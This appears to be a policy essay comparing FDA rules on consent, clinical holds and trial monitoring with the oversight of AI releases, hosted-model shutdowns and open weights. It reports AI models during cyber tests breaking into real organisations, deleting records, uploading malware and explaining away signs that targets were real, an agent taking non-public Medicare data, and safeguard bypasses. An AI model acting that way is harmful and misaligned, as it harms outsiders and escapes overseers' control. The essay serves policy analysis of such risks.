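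For soldiers, only the President can waive consent, and only for a particular military operation. The Secretary of Defense must request the waiver and show, among other things, that the operation carries a substantial risk of exposure to something likely to kill or seriously injure, and that no satisfactory alternative exists. A review board with at least three members from outside the federal government must approve the plan. Each soldier gets a written information sheet. The waiver lasts at most a year unless renewed, and the Defense Department must publish a notice of it.

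FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) introduced what FDA called a narrow exception to informed consent for research on emergency patients, such as people unconscious after a cardiac arrest. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. The researchers must also consult representatives of the patients' communities, publish the plan and its risks before they begin, and publish the results afterward. An independent committee monitors the data. Patients or their families must hear about the study as early as possible, and may then withdraw.

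FDA has additional grounds for a clinical hold when a study uses the military or emergency exception to informed consent. According to FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements*, the agency can hold an emergency study on any of the ordinary grounds or if the study does not meet the special criteria. It can hold a military study if the President has not granted the waiver. Emergency studies also cannot start automatically after thirty days, as other studies can.

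Missing consent leads to stricter control only when the risk is serious. When the risk is minimal, a review board can waive consent without special permission from FDA. The same distinction seems sensible for AI. An update that shortens a chatbot's summaries does not need the same precautions as a model that can break into computer networks, even though the public has consented to neither.

The emergency criteria are a weak argument against AI releases because FDA wrote them for unconscious patients. Taken literally, they would rule out almost any release, since users are conscious and able to consent, and most are not in mortal danger. The substitutes for consent are more useful. Researchers who cannot ask each person must still consult the community, announce the risks in advance and accept independent monitoring. A developer could do all three before a general release.

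### Is a release an experiment on the public?

Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance, argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that AI companies are already running the kind of study these rules were meant to control. Software companies used to finish a product and then sell it. Many now keep it in permanent "beta", watching how people use it and revising it as they go, so users become test subjects without being told. Taylor regards generative AI as an extreme case with no formal mechanism for considering harm, and cites students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs containing invented cases. Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to cover such tests, and to stop treating safety as the responsibility of individuals.

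In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 article in The Hill, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi criticizes OpenAI's policy of releasing its products gradually and learning from their use. He argues that if a drug company with known safety problems announced that it would sell its drug gradually so that people could get used to it, nobody would take the company seriously. He wants AI companies to test their products on informed volunteers first. He also calls gradual deployment "utterly empty as a safety measure", which goes too far. Releasing a product in steps limits how many people a hidden fault can reach before anyone notices it, provided the company pauses between steps to check for faults.

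One reply is that ordinary products are also sold without research-style consent. Carmakers learn about faults from drivers, and restaurants try new dishes on customers. If watching people use a product and then improving it counts as human experimentation, nearly every business experiments on humans, and the term is too broad to justify special rules. The federal rules for publicly funded research define research more narrowly, as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Most product launches don't fit that definition.

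Some uses of AI do fit it. Sen and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which University of Zurich researchers had AI bots join debates on Reddit while posing as real people, including rape survivors and therapists. Over a month the bots posted about 1,700 comments in 404 discussions, and the people they were trying to persuade didn't know. Companies' A/B tests, such as the one OpenAI ran before its sycophantic GPT-4o update, fit it only partly, because they are experiments in the statistical sense but their purpose is to choose a product.

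The "experiment" argument therefore only partly succeeds as a claim about definitions. But the reply about ordinary products is weaker when the comparison is with drugs. Patients who take an approved drug don't need to sign a research consent form either, because FDA has already approved the drug. Drug law therefore offers two ways to expose people to a new substance. A company can experiment on volunteers who have given informed consent, under a review board and the threat of a hold, or it can sell to the public after approval. A developer that puts a new model into general release normally does neither. Whether it should have to depends on how dangerous the model is, not on whether the release is called an experiment, since most products reach the market without prior approval and cause little trouble.

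### Risk to bystanders in drug research

User consent, however good, covers only users. Medical researchers face a smaller version of this problem. Some vaccines and gene therapies contain live viruses, which may leave a treated person's body and reach someone else, a process called shedding. In the best-known case, children given the oral polio vaccine can pass its weakened virus to people around them, which sometimes immunizes those people and very occasionally paralyzes one. For gene therapies based on viruses or bacteria, FDA recommends that sponsors measure shedding, because the product could spread to untreated people such as relatives and health workers.

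Research ethics has been slow to deal with risks to bystanders. Seema Shah, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2018 that research regulation handles these risks poorly. They had served on a panel that considered whether researchers could ethically infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to develop a vaccine. The volunteers could consent, but their sexual partners and any future fetuses might also be infected. The panel concluded such a trial could not be justified at that time.

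Sen and colleagues take their framework from studies in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a disease. It includes two safeguards for third parties. Researchers should keep the infection from spreading beyond the participants, and they should tell volunteers about the risk to others when they seek consent. Telling volunteers may persuade them to be careful, but it doesn't inform the third parties themselves, and only containment protects those people directly.

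The clinical hold fits these cases awkwardly, because its ordinary grounds don't include harm to people outside the study. FDA can presumably still raise viral shedding when discussing the plan with the sponsor. But a virus spreads mainly to people near the subject, while an AI agent with an internet connection can harm people without being near them.

### Outsiders reached during AI tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. None of the tests involved a member of the public. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information inside a fictional network and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

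The outcomes varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same episode, it usually carried on.
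- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Such events were rare. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found six such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from other kinds of work, found the January incident again but nothing else as severe. But developers run so many tests that a rare failure has many chances to occur.

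The affected organizations could hardly have objected, because they didn't know. Anthropic began its review only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing. A trial subject who feels ill can call the investigator and leave the study, but a company can't withdraw if it doesn't know a model is inside its network.

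Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Whether the failure was one of operations or alignment matters for choosing a remedy, but the people affected had not consented in either case.

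The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents the company had studied in depth. In this respect, a test run was more dangerous to outsiders than the same model would have been in public use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

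### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began in June 2026 with a much more ordinary task, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it obtained both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the episode "during internal training and evaluation". The company eventually named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

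The direct harm seems to have been small. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and that the deputy prime minister described the data as not particularly sensitive. There is also some doubt about whether the agent "hacked" the site. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the site's own archived code pointed visitors to data that needed no password. But OpenAI notified the Australian government that the model had also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

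The delay in reporting the incident was worse than the damage it caused. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened, but didn't email the responsible agency until September 10. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident roughly eight days after that.

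Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator. Its standards would require frontier developers to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment and to quickly report serious incidents to the government, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). These duties would start well before release, when a drug would not yet need an IND. An AI agent under test can affect a stranger on another continent even when the model has no users.

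### Does missing consent weaken the precedent?

One could conclude that the clinical hold is of little use as a precedent here. FDA uses its power over trials, including the hold, to police the relationship between an investigator and a volunteer, who takes an unproven drug partly for the sake of future patients and relies on the investigator's knowledge and good faith. A developer has no such relationship with an Australian health agency that its model happens to find online. Someone who argues this way can still accept that AI needs regulation but prefer another precedent, such as the containment rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

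This is a fair description of what FDA's hold is for, but government doesn't therefore have less reason to intervene when nobody has consented. FDA can stop a study even if every subject understands it and wants to join. If government may protect people from a risk they have chosen, it is hard to see why it should have less power over a risk a company imposes on them. This argument should appeal even to people who find FDA paternalistic, since most of them accept that the law may prevent harm to others.

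The lack of consent strengthens the case for a power to delay releases, but it changes whom that power is meant to protect. The people most in need of protection may be neither trial subjects nor users, so FDA's listed grounds for a clinical hold would be a poor model here.

Missing consent alone doesn't justify holding a release, however. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and nobody concludes that each journey needs a permit. The risk also has to be serious, as it does under FDA's own exceptions, and seriousness is the hardest thing to establish for advanced models. Delay can also harm people who weren't consulted. A model that is good at breaking into networks is also good at finding weaknesses for defenders to repair, and a bank's customers might be safer if the bank got it sooner.

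A power meant to protect the public would also have to apply before release. If a government delayed a release by thirty days for more tests, and those tests were run without safeguards or proper isolation, they could expose outsiders to the model the government was trying to keep from them.

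## Monitoring and stopping: drug trials compared with hosted models

The power to suspend a study or a release protects people only if someone notices the harm and can end the exposure. Drug trials have formal rules for detecting harm and for stopping. The developer of a hosted model can often act faster than a drug company, but it mostly decides for itself what to look for, whom to tell and when to stop.

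### How a trial finds harm and stops

A trial's protocol schedules examinations and tests, so doctors look for harm even in subjects who feel well. A blood test, for example, can detect early liver damage in someone who has noticed no symptoms. When a subject has a serious adverse event, the investigator must tell the sponsor immediately, whether or not the drug seems to be the cause.

The sponsor then decides whether it must notify FDA. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires a report if a reaction is serious, unexpected and plausibly due to the drug. Serious outcomes include death, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the investigator's brochure doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form. The sponsor must notify FDA and every investigator using the drug within 15 calendar days of deciding that the reaction qualifies. If an unexpected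 reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify FDA within 7 days of first hearing of it.

The evidence needed to suspect the drug depends on how common the event is. A single case of liver injury can be enough, because such injuries are uncommon and have a strong known link to drugs. A single heart attack in an elderly patient is weak evidence, so for events like that the sponsor has to compare how often they occur in people who took the drug and in people who didn't.

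In a blinded trial, the doctors don't know who is getting the drug, because knowing could bias the results. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, made up of experts who compare results between treatment groups as they come in. Committee members are often the only people who can see that comparison, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024). They advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor decides. FDA requires a committee only for emergency research without consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

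Many protocols also contain stopping rules, which fix in advance the results that will halt dosing. Suppose the rule is to stop if three of the first ten subjects have a serious reaction. The chance of stopping is about 1% if the true rate of such reactions is 5%, and about 83% if it is 40%. Lowering the threshold to two reactions raises those chances to about 9% and 95%, so the trial would stop dangerous drugs more often but also interrupt more acceptable ones. Setting the threshold beforehand helps because a sponsor that has spent years on a drug will be tempted to explain away the third case.

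Frequent checks cause false alarms too. If a committee compares two groups five times as results accumulate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm at each check, its overall risk is about 14%. Statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds for the early checks.

Investigators can also stagger the doses. If a reaction takes t minutes to appear and they dose one person every d minutes, about t/d people will have had the drug before the first reaction appears. Longer gaps between doses make the trial safer but slower.

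A sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must end the affected studies within five working days, according to eCFR's *Review of ongoing investigations*. It must also tell FDA, the review boards and every investigator who has ever taken part. A subject can leave, a review board can suspend its approval, and FDA can impose a hold, all without waiting for the sponsor.

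### What the developer of a hosted model can see and do

Most of these measures have some counterpart for a hosted model, but far fewer people see the data.

| In a drug trial | Who sees the data | For a hosted model | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled examinations and tests | Investigators, then the sponsor | Automatic checks on prompts and replies | The developer |
| Safety reports within 7 or 15 days | FDA and, for 15-day reports, all investigators | Incident reports, many of them voluntary | Officials, if the developer tells them |
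| Data monitoring committee | Its members, often alone | Internal safety teams; seldom an independent board | The developer |
| Stopping rules | Whoever the protocol assigns to apply them | Internal thresholds for pausing | The developer |
| Staggered dosing | Investigators | Gradual rollout | The developer |
| Taking one subject off the drug | The investigator and the sponsor | Blocking an account | The developer |
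| Clinical hold | FDA and the sponsor | Rollback or shutdown | The developer, and occasionally government |

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 are a fairly thorough example of such monitoring. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block requests or replies that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones, a similar trade-off to that of a cautious stopping rule. It also analyzes patterns of misuse afterward. To do this, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days, which it acknowledged was unpopular with customers.

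Monitoring of a hosted model can cover more and act faster than monitoring in a drug trial. A doctor may see a subject every week or two, whereas a classifier can check every message and refuse within seconds. A developer can also replace a faulty version for everyone at once, which a drug company cannot do with pills its subjects have already swallowed. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

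The developer of a hosted model sees only what people type, while a doctor in a drug trial examines the person. If harm surfaces three months after a conversation, a developer that keeps conversations for only 30 days may no longer have the record. Blocking an account is also less effective than taking a subject off a drug, because the user may open another account.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. A developer that tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior every day for a month would make 600 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect 30. Someone then has to decide which alarms to believe, and that person usually works for the company that wants to keep the product running. In blinded trials, the sponsor often cannot see such comparisons.

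Incident reporting is becoming less voluntary. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives frontier developers 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These deadlines are similar to FDA's, but the law's list of incidents is much narrower than FDA's definition of a serious reaction. Australia had no such deadline when OpenAI's agent got into its Medicare portal. If a 15-day deadline had started when OpenAI's security team documented that incident, it would have passed two weeks before the company sent its email.

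### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two running models offline. Italy's data protection authority had already led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023, although Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) called the US action the first time a government had blocked access to a live foundation model. The US case is the closest AI counterpart to the FDA suspending a study, because the order concerned the dangers of particular models and ended after their developer changed the safeguards.

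Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The Mythos release was something like a drug trial, while Fable was like a drug already on the market.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

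Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic. The two sides describe the calls very differently. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. Another told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ..." (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source denied that the company had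 ever refused to fix a problem.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. President Trump had signed the order that made government vetting of new models voluntary only ten days earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

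The letter left US citizens free to use both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone that night. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that selective enforcement was impractical because customers all over the world share the same cloud service. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the possibility that a total shutdown also served a political purpose. Ordinary caution seems enough to explain it, given the criminal penalties for letting the wrong person in.

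### The reasons given and the reasons missing

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick had cited the risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere using the models. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick could name a type of risk without explaining how Fable created it. A commentator in the Harvard Law Review found it odd that Commerce had relied on a rule specific to military-intelligence uses. On June 18, members of Congress asked for the factual basis of that finding in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

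Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said other departments had not reviewed the order because the law didn't require them to. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, that center's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company strengthened them and agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

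The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law most clearly covers a model's weights, which users of a hosted model never receive. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members doubted that existing law covered it.

### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the government's view. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

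Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and minor. It reported that many weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities Fable had found, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. In its view, the bypass gave access to no capability unique to Mythos. Anthropic argued that if government withdrew models over flaws like this one, every leading developer would essentially have to halt new releases.

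The public evidence favors Anthropic on the narrow technical question, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Testing the same task on other models is a reasonable substitute for a control group, because an ability that attackers can get elsewhere adds little to the danger. The government could reply that if testers found one bypass within three days, others might follow, with no guarantee that they would also be minor. That is true, but it applies to every model with safeguards, and Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. The argument would justify a general rule about powerful models more easily than an emergency order against one company.

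An official also told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. In a clinical hold, FDA lists deficiencies that the sponsor can correct, whereas Anthropic could do little to repair the government's defenses.

### What the shutdown cost, and how it ended

The disruption was smaller than it might have been because Fable had been live for only three days, so few organizations depended on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Network defenders probably lost the most. Companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, and Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that the halt would give them less time to prepare. More than a hundred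 technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban. British member of parliament Al Carns said that researchers, companies and hospitals in his country had lost access to a model they were studying or trying out. An expert quoted in Scientific American argued that the ban could also hurt American security if it left allies' critical infrastructure exposed.

Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on June 26 Commerce allowed Mythos to return for a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide on July 1, after about two and a half weeks offline.

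Fable returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Refused requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant bypasses and misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents these promises as apparent conditions for getting back online. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, but it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

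Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a common scale for rating how severe a bypass is. Their proposal has four criteria: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. An agreed scale might have narrowed the June dispute, which was mostly about the first criterion.

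FDA has thirty days to explain a hold in writing, so a sponsor might wait longer for its reasons than Fable was offline. The main difference is that FDA must explain a hold, base it on grounds known in advance, and answer the sponsor's response by a deadline. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but it still judged FDA's established process more predictable than private negotiations with the White House. Anthropic itself wants government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

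### What a shutdown does not undo

Switching off a hosted model prevents new replies, but earlier replies remain wherever users saved them. Any attack program written with Fable between June 9 and June 12 would still have worked on June 13. Switching off a model also doesn't undo attacks already under way. Shutting down Claude Mythos 5 would not have cleaned the outside systems that installed its malicious upload during Anthropic's tests.

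A shutdown also fails if someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can run a copy on other machines. Rivals can capture part of a model's ability without stealing its weights. They collect its answers and train their own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of gathering more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Blocking those accounts ended the collection, but the companies kept what they had already gathered.

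The value of a shutdown depends on how much harm is still to come. It is high when the danger grows with continued use, as with a flattering chatbot, and low when one successful request is enough to cause the harm.

### When stopping does harm

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many people had built their working habits around the older model, and some treated it as a friend. Their protests led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise on August 8 to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

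Users would have felt the same loss if a regulator had ordered GPT-4o's withdrawal, although OpenAI withdrew it without being ordered to, and for reasons other than safety. FDA can limit this kind of harm by letting existing patients stay on a held drug when that is safer for them. It goes further for some studies that are not designed as rigorous comparisons. When it holds such a study because a better treatment exists or because the study is drawing patients away from a controlled trial, FDA ordinarily intends to stop new enrollment without ending access for people already on the drug.

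A regulator could do something similar with a hosted model by closing it to new users while existing ones stay, or by setting a notice period. This would suit a model whose main risk is to its users. It would not have met the government's concern about Fable, because a hostile intelligence service with an account would have been an existing user.

Even when the risk is to users, continued access isn't always kind, because the people who most want to keep a chatbot may include some whom it is making worse. With a drug, a doctor can examine the patient and decide whether to stop at once or taper the dose. OpenAI had no one to make that judgment for the users who missed GPT-4o, and could only restore the model for all subscribers or for none.

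### Trials that nobody could stop in time

Stopping a drug trial protects participants less reliably than the comparison so far may suggest. Some injuries happen too fast for monitoring to help, and others appear too late or continue after the last dose.

TGN1412 is the standard example of harm that came too fast to stop. In March 2006, staff at a private research unit in a London hospital gave this antibody, meant to treat leukemia and immune diseases, to people for the first time. They gave it to six healthy men and a placebo to two others, dosing the men about ten minutes apart. Each of the six had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of his dose, and all then suffered multiple organ failure. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers. By the formula for staggered dosing, an interval of ten minutes and a reaction time of up to 90 minutes allow as many as nine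 people to receive a drug before the first reaction is plain, and only six received it in this trial. Waiting a day after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five.

OpenAI's sycophantic update also reached everyone before the company saw the problem. OpenAI could then restore the old version, while the doctors in London could only treat the reaction.

Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, caused harm that emerged slowly. In 1993, investigators at the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 patients in a trial planned to last 24 weeks, and examined them every week or two. Earlier trials had lasted four weeks or less. In the thirteenth week, one patient suddenly developed liver failure, and the investigators stopped the drug for everyone. Seven patients nevertheless became severely ill, and some kept getting worse for weeks after their last dose, because the drug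 had damaged their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Five died, and the other two survived only after liver transplants. The investigators had monitored closely and stopped promptly, but patients had taken the fatal doses weeks before the tests revealed the danger.

Gene therapies are even harder to reverse, since many make a lasting change to a patient's cells and doctors have no general way to remove the new gene. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London began treating boys born without a working immune system, using a virus to insert a healthy copy of the faulty gene. The treatment gave most of the 20 boys a working immune system. But the virus had sometimes inserted the gene next to one that can cause cancer, and five boys developed leukemia two to six years after treatment, one of whom died.

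When a treatment cannot be reversed, a hold on its trial can protect only the people who have not yet received it. For gene therapies that insert themselves into a patient's DNA, FDA therefore recommends that sponsors follow subjects for up to 15 years, so that doctors can catch and treat any harm that appears later.

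## Published weights: a release that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, and the Commerce Department could force Fable 5 offline, because each model's developer controlled access to it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people get their own copies, and neither the developer nor a government can find them all. A hold on an irreversible drug treatment still protects everyone who has not yet had it, but a published model can keep harming new people as long as someone has a copy.

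### Why nobody can take the weights back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can pass them on and run the model on a machine with no internet connection. The developer can't see what people ask that copy, block an abusive user or install a fix. It can publish a corrected version, but people may keep the old one, especially if they want to exploit its faults.

Safeguards inside the weights offer limited protection. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as much easier than defeating the safeguards of a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. It adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

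*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face, released between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. It also found 8,164 copies of such models compressed to run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 per model. Excluding these copies, makers released about 89 models a month until November 2025, when a new tool automated much of the work, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

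The repackaged copies make removal largely ineffective. One account that had posted 936 of them disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies survive elsewhere. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so a sharing site could slow the spread by acting against those accounts, but it couldn't retrieve what others had downloaded.

These counts don't measure harm. 10a Labs used a language model to classify 1,643 applications built on altered models, labeling a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Nobody checked the classifier's accuracy against human judgments.

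### How quickly copies spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models. Downloads of models from the United States, China and Europe reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. The first days matter most for a recall. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), matching the tenth-best release on record took about 24,000 downloads in the first week and 500,000 in the first month. One larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, had 822,000 downloads within a week.

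Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, which inflates the count, while a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people. This uncertainty hardly matters for a recall, because a few dozen copies held by people who won't delete them are enough to defeat it, and a popular model probably passes that number within hours.

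### How far open models trail closed ones

The permanence of published weights matters more the closer published models are to the best closed ones. *International AI Safety Report 2025* estimated that they lagged by less than a year and that the gap was shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute gave a more precise estimate for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

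AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because attackers may soon have similar abilities without the safeguards. Its testers met little resistance from the open models' own safeguards. AISI also warns that the result may not predict how fast open models will match the large jump closed models made in April 2026.

Governments had an unusual chance to test the next open model before its weights were published. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and announced that it would publish the weights by July 27. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in between. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps with their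 safeguards turned off. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these steps.

The institutes published their findings on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. A regulator with the power to delay the release might well have allowed it, since the model was clearly weaker than the leading closed models. But the institutes had about a week to test the model, could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted it, and had no authority to ask for more time. In November Moonshot published the weights of a successor, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

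### Testing the model an attacker could make

Developers of open models have often tested how reliably the finished model refuses dangerous requests. These tests are a poor guide to the risk when attackers can remove the refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for developers to assess what a model could do after malicious retraining.

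Before OpenAI published its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not build one like it from scratch. The team played that attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. It first trained the model to almost never refuse, without reducing its abilities, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

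The threshold for danger was OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity, where the model stayed below o3 and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

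OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this treatment, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. It published the weights, and by late May 2026 people had downloaded the two models about 106 million times.

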